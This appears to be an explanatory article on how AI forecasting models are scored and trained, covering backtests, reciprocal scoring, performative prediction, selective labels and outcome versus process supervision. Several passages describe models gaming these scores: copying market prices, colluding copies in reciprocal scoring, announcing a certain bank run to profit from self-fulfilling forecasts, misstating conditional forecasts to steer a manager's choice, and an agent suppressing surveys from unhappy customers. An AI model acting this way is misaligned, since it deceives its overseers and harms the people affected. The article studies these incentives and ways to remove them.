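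Copying the price is also the easiest way for a model to exploit this standard in training. Hiding the price helps, but it may still appear in news articles or in the training data. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every model the price and measuring how much the model's prediction improves on it. This removes the benefit of copying, but evaluators can't measure the improvement until the outcome is known.

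A compromise is to compare today's forecast with next month's market price, which a model can't copy. Goel and colleagues found a few markets, including one on the Super Bowl, in which GPT-5.5's forecasts moved before the price did. In other markets, its forecasts lagged behind the price or did much worse. A model trained on later prices might learn to predict traders' enthusiasm instead of the event, and if it could also trade, it might push the price in a small market toward its own forecast.

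### Reciprocal scoring

Some questions have no market and will take decades to resolve. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring for them in 2021. Two groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question separately, and the members of each group try to predict the other group's median:

Reciprocal score = (forecast − other group's median)²

If the other group is skilled and careful, the best way to predict its answer should be to study the evidence and work out what a good forecaster would conclude. Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested this on questions that did resolve and found that people scored on how well they predicted another group's answer were about as accurate as people scored on the outcomes.

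The method assumes that the groups have no large error in common. It also discourages forecasters from using knowledge that the others lack. A forecaster who has good private reasons to believe the probability is 70%, but expects the other group to say 40%, gets the best score by saying 40%.

Language models could exploit this more easily than people could. Two copies of the same model can predict each other almost perfectly without any skill at forecasting. Different models share much of their training data, and models trained against one another could settle on a convention, such as answering 10% to any question about a disaster. At least one group should therefore consist of people, or of models that have already done well on resolved questions and aren't being trained on this score.

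### Surrogate outcomes

A different approach is to wait for an early result that predicts the final one. *The Surrogate Index* (2019), by Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang, describes how to do this for the effects of policies. Researchers use older data to estimate how several short-term results together predict the long-term result, then apply that estimate to the short-term results of a new policy.

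Suppose that, in older data, people who had a job 18 months after joining a training program worked 60% of the time over the following years, and those without a job at 18 months worked 30% of the time. A new program raises the share with a job at 18 months from 40% to 50%. The estimated long-term effect on time worked is 0.10 × (60% − 30%), or three percentage points.

The estimate is right only if the program affects later employment entirely through the short-term results, and if those results predict later employment as they did in the older data. A program that placed people in jobs that ended after two years would look much better than it was. Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training experiment in California. Using employment data from the first year and a half, they could have estimated the effect on employment over nine years.

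This evidence is about the average effect of a policy, and it doesn't show that an early result can be used to grade a single forecast. First-year sales may predict ten-year survival well on average across companies, but poorly for a particular company. A model trained to predict or improve early sales could also learn to recommend discounts that raise those sales but hurt the company later.

Wording can inflate a score of this kind, as it can in forecasts of future research. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models read a field's recent papers and propose five ideas researchers might pursue. A forecast counted as realized if a matching paper appeared within about three months. A match is weak evidence of foresight, because the paper may be a routine continuation of existing work.

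When the models worked from a summary of the field, at least one idea matched a paper in 95% of tests for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and in 76% for the much larger GPT-4.1. Reviewers who didn't know which ideas had matched judged Qwen's ideas to be broader. A broad idea such as "Make language models more reliable in medicine" will match some paper almost every month, while an exact method might never appear. Qwen kept some of its lead under a stricter matching rule, and it's unclear from the study how much of the lead came from breadth. But a model trained on this score could improve it by making its ideas vaguer.

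### Choosing a substitute

For questions that resolve within a few months, a clean backtest is usually the best choice because it uses real outcomes. It is less informative about forecasts for 2035, since a model's knowledge cutoff is rarely more than a year or so in the past. For long-range forecasts, researchers can reject those that contradict one another and compare the rest with an expert crowd's forecasts. They should first check, on questions that resolve sooner, that this substitute for outcomes ranks forecasters roughly as the outcomes do, and they should not use it to train the model.

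| Method | Delay | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | None, once the events have resolved | High: a dated archive and careful screening of questions | The model learns the outcome from the question, a search or its training |
| Consistency checks | None | Low: several related forecasts for each question | Consistent forecasts can all be wrong |
| Market price or expert crowd | None if a forecast already exists | Low for an existing market, high for a new expert panel | Copying gets a perfect score, and a better forecaster gets a penalty |
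| Reciprocal scoring | Days or weeks | High: two separate groups of skilled forecasters | Both groups make the same mistake |
| Surrogate outcome | Months instead of years | High: older data that include the long-term result | The early result improves but the final one doesn't |

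## When does the observed outcome give the wrong verdict?

The observed outcome can mislead when the prediction changed what happened, when records show the outcomes of only some cases, when the question concerns something that never took place, or when someone resolves the question incorrectly. Waiting longer doesn't solve any of these problems, but each has a partial remedy, which usually takes a lot of money or effort.

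### Predictions that change what happens

If a bank predicts that a loan applicant may default, it charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give this example in *Performative Prediction* (2020) and call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. They evaluate a model by its performative risk, which is its average error on the cases that arise when people act on its predictions.

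A performative prediction can be accurate and still do harm. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumor's growth rate, and stops treating the patients with the worst prognosis. These are the patients with fast-growing tumors, which respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. Some invented figures show the result:

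| Tumor | Alive after six months when everyone got treatment | Alive after six months with the model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% (still treated) |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% (no longer treated) |

If the two groups are the same size, ten more patients in every hundred die within six months. But the model now seems better at telling patients apart, because the chance that it ranked a patient who survived above one who died rises from 60% to 71%, counting ties as half.

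A calibration check would detect a change, because the model gave the fast-growing group a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survived. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new records, it will predict 20%, which will be accurate as long as the hospital withholds treatment. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it helped produce gives the same model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) warns that stability can mean little when predictions fulfill themselves.

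A warning can look wrong because people heeded it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast that a disease will spread, which leads to drastic public health measures and then appears mistaken. The same can happen in a hospital if a model gives one group of patients a 40% risk of a heart attack and an equally large group 10%, and doctors then give the first group a drug that cuts their risk to 15%. The chance that the model ranks a patient who has a heart attack above one who doesn't falls from 70% to 56%. A hospital that looked only at this figure might withdraw the model even though it was saving lives.

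Poor calibration after deployment isn't a sign of harm either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated in use, it has made no difference to patients. Either their treatment stayed the same, or it changed only where the treatment has no effect. A useful model therefore has to lose some calibration.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best remedy is a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen clinicians and not to others, then compares their patients' outcomes. The trial needs many clinicians because patients of the same clinician receive similar care. It measures whether using the model helps on average, not whether its forecasts are accurate. A central bank can't run such a trial for its inflation forecast because it has only one economy.

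### The incentive to steer events

If forecasters can influence events, the Brier score no longer rewards only honesty. In the extreme case, the event's probability becomes whatever the forecaster announces. Every forecast f is then accurate, and its expected Brier score is f × (1 − f). A forecast of 50% has an expected score of 0.25, a forecast of 90% has 0.09, and a forecast of 100% has 0, the best possible score. The forecaster scores best by making the event certain or impossible, regardless of which would be better for everyone else.

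Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, analyze the more realistic case of partial influence. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the real probability becomes:

Probability of a run = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

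Three announcements make themselves exactly true: 10%, 60% and 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues call these fixed points and treat them as the honest forecasts. None of them gets the best score:

| Announced probability | Resulting probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI does best by announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes one very likely. Announcing 10% would have been just as accurate as announcing 90%, with far less risk to the bank.

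Switching to another standard scoring rule doesn't help. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule fails in some cases, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest, unless it is at an extreme such as 0 or 100%. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, they also give a limit on the error:

Error ≤ influence × distance of the forecast from 50%

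Influence here means how far the real probability moves for each point the forecast moves. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin as an example. Suppose an event has a 70% chance if the forecaster says 50%, and each further ten points in the forecast add two points to the real probability. The honest forecast is 75%, with an expected score of 0.188. Announcing 83% raises the real probability to only 77%, but the expected score improves to 0.183. That forecast is 6.7 points too high, which is exactly the limit (0.2 × 33.3 points).

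In 948 simulated questions with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecasts were off by 0.10 on average, about the error from overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The simulations used random, simple forms of influence and no real forecasting model, so they measure what the score rewards, not what current AI systems do.

### Ways to remove the incentive

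For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can make the best forecast as close to honest as desired if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that this makes the stakes extremely uneven. An expert might have millions of dollars at stake on forecasts near 67% and only a few cents on forecasts near 50%. For questions with three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can bring the best forecast that close to honest.

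Another option is to change how the model learns. The trainer holds the real probability fixed, moves the forecast to match it, updates the probability and repeats. The resulting forecast is honest but may still lead to a bad outcome. In the bank example, training that starts at 50% ends at a forecast of 10%, while training that starts at 70% ends at 90% and a probable bank run.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring only forecasts that nobody read. Occasionally, and at random, the system hides the forecast from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the forecast automatically. The rest of the time, people read the forecast and it isn't scored. The AI can't improve its score by influencing readers, because nobody reads the forecasts that are scored.

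The main drawback is that the AI predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, an AI predicted the profits of invented companies. If people saw the prediction, the profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the prediction. The AI learned to predict 6 for a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw the prediction. Publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8, which made the forecast wrong. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, because it would have raised the profit to 10.5.

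Hiding forecasts also leaves most outcomes unscored. The earlier example needed 784 scored outcomes to detect a ten-point error. If the system hides one forecast in 100, it has to make 78,400 forecasts to collect that many. Some of the hidden forecasts may be warnings that people needed. The method also fails if someone whose forecast was hidden asks another AI the same question, since people may then act on the second answer.

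Backtests avoid the steering problem more easily, because a forecast made today can't change last year's events. But backtests can't show how accurate the model will be once people act on its forecasts, or whether acting on them will help.

### Outcomes that exist for only some cases

A judge deciding on bail has to predict whether a defendant will come back to court. The court finds out only if the judge releases the defendant. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The outcomes are the labels, and earlier decisions determine which ones researchers can see.

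A bad forecast can look accurate when outcomes are known for only some cases. Suppose 100 defendants have the same age, charge and criminal record. The judge releases the 40 whose families came to the hearing, and four of them miss their court date. An algorithm that uses only these three facts predicts a 10% risk for all 100, which matches the known outcomes. But if half of the 60 jailed defendants would have missed court if released, the true figure is 34%. More outcomes from defendants released the same way wouldn't reveal the error.

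*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem using data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City. Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict who would miss court. Cases were assigned to judges almost at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore start with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, since those defendants' outcomes were known. They had the algorithm select the riskiest of these defendants for jail and compared the results with those of stricter judges.

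The stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more of their defendants than the lenient judges did, and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. If they had jailed the same number in order of predicted risk, they could have reduced missed court dates by 32.9%. This method, called contraction, needs many judges who differ in leniency and get similar cases. It also can't test an algorithm that would release people whom even the lenient judges jail.

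To estimate the effect of letting the algorithm decide every case, Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in the missing outcomes. They assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, an assumption that fails in the example of the families. Under this assumption, the algorithm could have reduced missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people. They report similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges could see that the algorithm couldn't.

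A randomized trial requires fewer assumptions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either released defendants without a deposit or required cash bail. In randomly chosen cases, the judge received a recommendation from a simple risk formula. The researchers could calculate the difference between the judge's error rates with and without the recommendations, even though they knew neither rate. The recommendations made no significant difference.

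The trial gave only a range for how the formula would have done on its own. In 9.4% of the cases decided without the recommendation, the judge required cash bail although the formula recommended release. The formula was right and the judge wrong in all of these cases if every defendant would have behaved well without cash bail, and the reverse if every defendant would have behaved badly. This half of the trial alone therefore leaves a range 18.8 percentage points wide for the difference between the two error rates. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains how combining the two halves of the trial narrows the range.

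It was narrow enough to show that the formula alone did significantly worse than the judge for missed court dates and for new violent crimes. A large language model also did worse than the judge. The formula recommended cash bail in about 37% of the cases decided without its help, while the judge required it in 25%, so many of the formula's errors were unnecessary recommendations of cash bail. The New York comparison held the jailing rate equal and used a more complex algorithm, which may be why the algorithm did better there.

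D'Amour found the same problem in lending. Repayment records showed whether an AI was right to reject someone the loan officers had approved, but there were no records for people the AI would have approved and the officers refused. A lender can obtain the missing outcomes by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though more loans will default. But a court that released dangerous defendants at random would put the public at risk.

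### Conditional questions and causes

A conditional question asks what will happen if something else happens first, such as whether there will be a recession if the Democrats win an election. If they lose, the question never resolves, so a forecaster who predicts the economy under each of two possible winners can be scored on only one of the forecasts.

Even accurate conditional forecasts can mislead people about causes. Alexander points out that a bad economy might help the Democrats win in 2026 and then last into 2027. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before the election, and the Democrats have an 80% chance of winning if it is bad and a 40% chance if it is good. Suppose also that, whoever wins, a bad economy has a 90% chance of staying bad the next year and a good one has a 10% chance of turning bad.

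In this example, the economy has a 63% chance of being bad in 2027 if the Democrats win and a 30% chance if the Republicans win. A forecaster who gives these figures is perfectly accurate. But a voter who reads them as the effect of the election would be wrong, because the winner makes no difference to the economy.

Statisticians write the conditional probability as P(Y | X), the chance of Y when X happens. The causal probability is P(Y | do(X)), the chance of Y when someone makes X happen without changing anything else beforehand. Some forecasting services offer both. For example, FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells users to use a separate causal function when they control the condition.

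One remedy is to add more conditions. If the forecaster also specifies that the economy was bad before the election, the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is 90% under either winner, and the misleading difference disappears. But the forecaster has to include every important common cause. Ten yes-or-no conditions create 1,024 combinations, and only one will occur. Alexander notes that an AI could easily make that many forecasts. At least one company does something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works.

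When people use conditional forecasts to choose between options, forecasters also have an incentive to steer the choice. Suppose plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B has 10%, and a manager will carry out whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster gets plan A chosen and expects a Brier score of 0.24. A forecaster who forecasts plan B accurately but claims that plan A has only a 5% chance gets plan B chosen and expects a better score of 0.09. The false forecast is never checked because the manager doesn't carry out plan A.

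Randomizing the choice can fix this. If the manager picks the less promising plan 1% of the time and counts the forecaster's score for it 100 times, with a matching correction for the other plan, the forecaster gains nothing by steering the manager's choice. The drawback is that the manager must sometimes carry out a plan that everyone expects to fail. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that training an AI with very small probabilities would require very large amounts of data, and proposes making several forecasters compete instead.

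### Replaying a game with one change

The Forecasting Research Institute is studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on Civilization. Alexander explained in November 2026 that researchers can load an old saved game, change exactly one thing and see what happens. This lets them observe the outcomes both with and without the change, which is impossible in the real world.

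Lee and colleagues described the institute's method in June. They copy a saved game at turn 60, make a change, let the game continue and score forecasts against what happens in the changed version. The two changes they tried were switching a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. The original and changed games can also differ by chance, so estimating an effect precisely takes many replays.

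In a test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the question included a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was the change to a republic, its score was 0.360. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was responding to the change and not just to the conditional wording. But 0.360 is also much worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations, too small to measure causal forecasting skill reliably.

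Success in a game may not carry over to reality. Freeciv has fixed rules, and its computer-controlled opponents don't adapt as people do. On ordinary questions, the rank correlation between models' scores in the game and their scores on real-world ForecastBench questions was 0.43, so the game measures some of the same skill but far from all of it. There is no such comparison for causal questions, because in the real world we can't observe what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

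About a year before Alexander's article, the institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought models were still behind the best human forecasters on such questions. A new benchmark was due within a few months.

### When the recorded answer is wrong

Some outcomes mislead only because someone recorded them incorrectly. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, measured how often this happens when AI records the outcomes. Their system wrote 1,499 questions about late 2025, and three AI agents based on Gemini 3 Pro resolved them in January 2026. The three disagreed on 131 questions, which a fourth agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 also answered.

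A human expert then checked 100 of the questions and found errors in four. Two had the wrong yes-or-no answer, and two should have had no answer. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

The expert would have annulled three of the 100 questions for lack of data. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources named in the other two didn't publish the required figures. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus, where people write the questions.

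Errors in the recorded outcomes worsen the scores of confident forecasters most. Suppose 2% of yes-or-no outcomes are reversed at random. A forecaster who says 50% still gets a Brier score of 0.25, but the average score of one who correctly says 99% rises from 0.010 to 0.029 (lower is better). Models that avoid extreme probabilities will therefore look better than they should, especially under the logarithmic score.

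Errors that aren't random can also favor one model. Gemini 3 Pro was the best forecaster in the test, with a Brier score of 0.134, compared with 0.149 for GPT-5. If a model misreads an ambiguous rule in the same way when it forecasts and when it resolves the question, it gets credit for a wrong answer. Suppose this happened on 2% of questions, and Gemini assigned the wrongly recorded answer a probability of 70% while GPT-5 assigned it 30%. Gemini's score would improve by 0.008, about half of its lead. Bosse and colleagues didn't test for this, but using a different company's model to resolve the questions would reduce the risk.

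A person took 13 minutes to check each question carefully, or about 325 hours for the full set. Checking only the 131 disputed questions would take 28 hours, but would miss any mistake that all three agents made. Annulling unclear questions takes even less time, but it can remove surprises that a good forecaster anticipated. For example, a forecaster who expected the government shutdown would get no credit on a question that the shutdown made impossible to resolve.

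## Should predictive models be trained on outcomes or on judgments of their reasoning?

A model that only states probabilities should be trained mainly on outcomes, with judgments of its reasoning as a supplement. The case for judging the reasoning is stronger if the model also acts, because it can then influence the outcomes that determine its reward.

Errors in a standard do more damage in training than in testing. If a judge prefers longer explanations, as the tournament's raters did, a test based on its ratings will misrank a few forecasts. But a model trained on those ratings will tend to write longer and longer explanations, because training reinforces whatever raises the rating.

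Researchers call training on final results outcome supervision, and training on judgments of the steps that lead to them process supervision.

### How training on outcomes works

Outcomes are attractive partly because they are cheap. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, write that "time creates free supervision", since events settle the questions without human annotators. Most projects use reinforcement learning, which works roughly as follows:

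1. Researchers collect questions that resolved after the model's training data ended, often with news from before a chosen forecast date.
2. The model writes several forecasts for each question, each with its own reasoning.
3. A program scores the forecasts against the outcome. The reward is usually the Brier score with a minus sign, so that higher is better.
4. The program subtracts the question's average reward from each forecast's reward.
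5. Training makes the forecasts with above-average rewards more likely, including their reasoning, and the others less likely.

Suppose a model gives four forecasts for an event with a true probability of 30%. Step 4 produces these figures:

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.34 | +0.26 | +0.08 |
| 40% | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| 60% | +0.14 | −0.06 | 0 |
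| 80% | +0.26 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

On a single question, training on outcomes favors whichever forecast was closest to the outcome, even if it was far too confident. If such events happen about 30% of the time, training favors forecasts near 30% only over many similar questions.

A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides each figure by the standard deviation of the question's rewards. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can change the probability the model learns to state. Suppose the model's forecasts cluster around 10% for events that happen 10% of the time. Small differences between forecasts change the reward much more when such an event happens than when it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this contrast, so the events that happen have too little influence on training. With many closely spaced forecasts, the paper's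 formula gives a target of about 1% instead of 10%.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports this overconfidence in practice. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it.

### How much models improve

The same group had tried a simpler method a few months earlier. In Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, two small models each wrote two forecasts per question for 9,427 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The researchers marked the forecast in each pair that was closer to the outcome as better, then trained the models on the pairs with direct preference optimization, the method Cui and colleagues later used for share advice.

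They also trained control versions on randomly ranked pairs. On 2,300 new questions, the control for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, improved its Brier score by 0.007, while the version trained on real outcomes improved by 0.021. The control for the other model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, didn't improve. Most of the gain therefore came from the outcomes rather than from extra practice or exposure to the news.

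Ranking pairs, though, pushes forecasts toward 0 or 100% because it ignores the size of each error. If an event has a 30% chance, a forecast of 5% beats one of 25% in 70% of cases, even though 25% is closer to the true chance. This may be why the trained DeepSeek model made more very good forecasts but also slightly more very bad ones. Its Brier score was above 0.5 on 8.5% of questions, up from 7.5%.

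Later projects used reinforcement learning with larger models or more questions. One is Mantic's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, from a forecasting company, in March 2026. The scores below come from different tests, so only the change within each row is meaningful:

| Study | Model | Training questions | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 9,427 | Brier score | 0.212 | 0.197 |
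| Turtel and colleagues, May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 14B | Over 100,000, most of them machine-written | Brier score | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Mantic, March 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 | Metaculus baseline score (higher is better) | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026 | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 | Brier score, added up over all possible answers | 0.731 | 0.626 |

The 0.190 comes from combining seven forecasts per question, but a model trained with a modified GRPO scored 0.192. Both beat OpenAI's much larger o1, which scored 0.202. Market prices on the same questions scored 0.151, so training closed less than half the gap to the market.

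The evidence a model receives also affects how much it learns. Mantic's model gained seven points when it had research reports and tools for building probability distributions, but only three without them. Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained their model to search for its own evidence, forecasting each event on several dates before it resolved. Each outcome then provides several training examples, although chance in that outcome affects all of them.

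*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) also included searching in the training, which used 2,113 questions. It reports that the small model it trained scored 0.254 on 265 new questions, beating Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 (lower is better). Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, slightly better than either model. The questions were hard because the researchers had dropped those on which the market was nearly certain, but market prices still scored about 0.19. Training had clearer benefits elsewhere: the model answered nearly every question, up from 79%, and its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

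The choice of reward can matter as much as the data. Chandak and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 open-ended questions written from news articles, and compared three rewards on a separate set of 207 questions. Rewarding only correct answers made the model so overconfident that its Brier-type score fell below zero, which is the score a model would get by stating no confidence in any answer. When the reward was only the Brier-type score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.

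This is because the score gives almost no reward for a guess that is unlikely to be right. If the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, giving it with 5% confidence earns only 0.0025 on average, compared with 0 for "Unknown". Adding a point for each correct answer raises the average to 0.0525. The added point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still earns the highest average score by reporting its confidence honestly. With this combined reward, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy was the highest of the three.

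### When a bad argument turns out right

Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening. One argument weighs the evidence well and arrives at 30%, while another misreads a news article and arrives at 90%. If the event happens, the 30% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 and the 90% forecast gets 0.01, where lower is better, so training on the outcome makes the misreading more likely. Over many such events, the careless argument averages 0.57 and the careful one 0.21, so training eventually corrects the mistake if the model is trained on enough similar cases.

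Training on outcomes alone may not teach a model to reason well. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that US presidential elections come only once every four years, which leaves few outcomes to train on. It also contrasts forecasting with mathematics, where it is hard to reach the right answer by bad reasoning. A forecaster can often earn a higher reward just by moving closer to 0 or 100%, whether or not the evidence justifies it.

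Repeating questions makes this worse, because a model that has memorized an outcome does best by forecasting it with certainty. In their May 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues therefore used each question only once, in date order.

The written reasoning can also deteriorate, since the reward depends only on the final number. Some explanations in that study switched between English and Chinese or broke off mid-sentence. The researchers added penalties for gibberish, foreign-language text and missing explanations, which is already a crude way of judging the reasoning. Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to write reasoning that rationalizes the outcome, a problem such penalties would miss.

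One way to reduce the noise is to reward forecasts for being close to the market price. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) did this with 512 Polymarket questions and reports that small models trained this way beat the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5 when both had only a few paragraphs of information.

Lee, Yang and colleagues suggest relying on the market price when similar events are rare and on outcomes when they are common. Suppose an event has a 30% chance and the market price is off by ten percentage points. As an estimate of that chance, the price has a squared error of 0.01, while a single outcome has an average squared error of 0.21. The average of 21 independent outcomes would be about as accurate as the price, and averaging more would be more accurate. A model trained only on prices would also have difficulty learning to beat the market.

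### Adding judgments of the reasoning

Lee, Yang and colleagues propose keeping outcomes as a reward and adding others. An LLM judge could grade the reasoning, perhaps after training on experts' comparisons of arguments. Training could also reward the model for correct answers to related questions. If it expects a candidate to win an election, for example, it could forecast whether the candidate will lead the polls in October. Related questions are the safer addition because they test part of the argument against events, rather than against a judge's opinion of whether it sounds right.

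Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, left outcomes out of the reward. They had first looked for faults, such as overstated evidence, in 150 forecasts by leading models on 30 Polymarket questions. Forecasts with these faults were correct about as often as forecasts without them.

Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. But their result could also mean that these faults reduce accuracy only slightly, in which case penalizing them would achieve little. With only 30 questions, the comparison could also easily have missed a moderate difference.

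Their training experiment is better evidence. The model divides its research into segments, and after each one it writes a summary and clears the rest of its working memory. An LLM judge then grades the segment on its searches, use of evidence, inferences, probabilities and summary. The reward is the average grade, from 0 to 1, or −1 for a serious violation such as inventing a fact.

On 229 ForecastBench questions, this training improved the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 with one algorithm and to 0.176 with another. On 126 Polymarket questions, the better version improved the score from 0.162 to 0.147. Most of the improvement on the Polymarket questions came earlier, when the new way of organizing research and imitating examples together improved the score from 0.221 to 0.162. When the judge graded each forecast as a whole instead of in segments, the first algorithm barely changed the ForecastBench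 score and worsened the Polymarket score.

Training on judgments of reasoning can improve accuracy without any outcomes in the reward, at least in some setups. It is unknown whether this works better than training on outcomes, because Chai and colleagues' main comparison has no version trained on outcomes. The two trained models also wrote 14% and 24% more text. The extra reasoning may have improved the forecasts, or the judge may have scored longer responses higher.

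Chai and colleagues also prove that an ideal judge, whose grade equals the average reward for a piece of reasoning, would provide a better training signal than outcomes do. Training would move in the same direction as with outcomes but with less noise. In the earlier example, such a judge would penalize the careless argument by 0.57 every time, even when the event happened. The proof assumes that the judge already knows how well each kind of reasoning predicts, which someone would have to establish from outcomes.

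### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Models trained to judge answers can have poor reasons for their judgments if they learn only from final verdicts. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which grade other models' answers during training. They collected cases in which human experts had chosen the better of two answers and explained why, then measured how many of the experts' reasons each model also gave.

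In one case, the task was to write advertisements for an app called Tips in at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the same answer as the expert. o3 noticed that the other answer was too long and left out the app's name. o3-mini praised the winner's emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length. o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons, and o3-mini gave none. Across the whole test, they chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the reasons.

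Wang and colleagues then trained a reward model with this formula:

Reward = match with the expert's reasons × correctness of the verdict

The model receives little reward for a correct verdict with poor reasons and none for a wrong verdict. Compared with training on verdicts alone, training with this reward raised the match with experts' reasons from 25% to 37% and improved accuracy on two other tests by three and seven percentage points.

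This study uses human preferences as its outcomes, and its experts could see everything relevant when they gave their reasons. A forecasting expert's reasons, by contrast, may be wrong, so matching them is less valuable. The study supports checking the reasons behind a judge's grades, but it doesn't show that a judge can recognize which reasons lead to accurate predictions.

Adding a judge's grade to the Brier score can also distort the model's probabilities. Suppose the judge favors confident forecasts, giving a bonus that rises steadily by 0.1 as the forecast goes from 50% to 100%. A model whose actual estimate is 70% then maximizes its expected reward by reporting 80%. Hiding the probability from the judge removes this incentive, but it also prevents the judge from checking that the forecast follows from the argument. Using the judge only to reject invented facts and unreadable text avoids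 most of this problem.

### The safety argument for supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a nonprofit research organization, made a broader case for judging the steps in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They favor systems that divide a task into steps people can understand and check. In the short term, such systems can work on problems whose outcomes aren't available, including long-range forecasting and policy decisions. Stuhlmüller and Byun fear that, in the long term, powerful systems trained on outcomes would learn to game the measures of success, with catastrophic results.

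Suppose a company rewards an AI agent for high customer satisfaction scores. The agent could raise the scores by improving the service or by keeping the survey from unhappy customers. A reader of Ought's post replied that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome well than to improve complicated procedures. In this example, that would mean surveying customers independently of the agent. This works if people can foresee how the agent might cheat, which becomes harder as the agent becomes more capable.

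*MONA* (2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", offers a method for cheating that nobody foresees. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, including much later ones. MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

Ordinary credit for an action = immediate reward + later rewards

MONA's credit for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

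The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognizes as useful. If an action looks pointless to the overseer but would succeed ten steps later through a trick, the agent gets no credit for that success, so training does not reinforce the trick.

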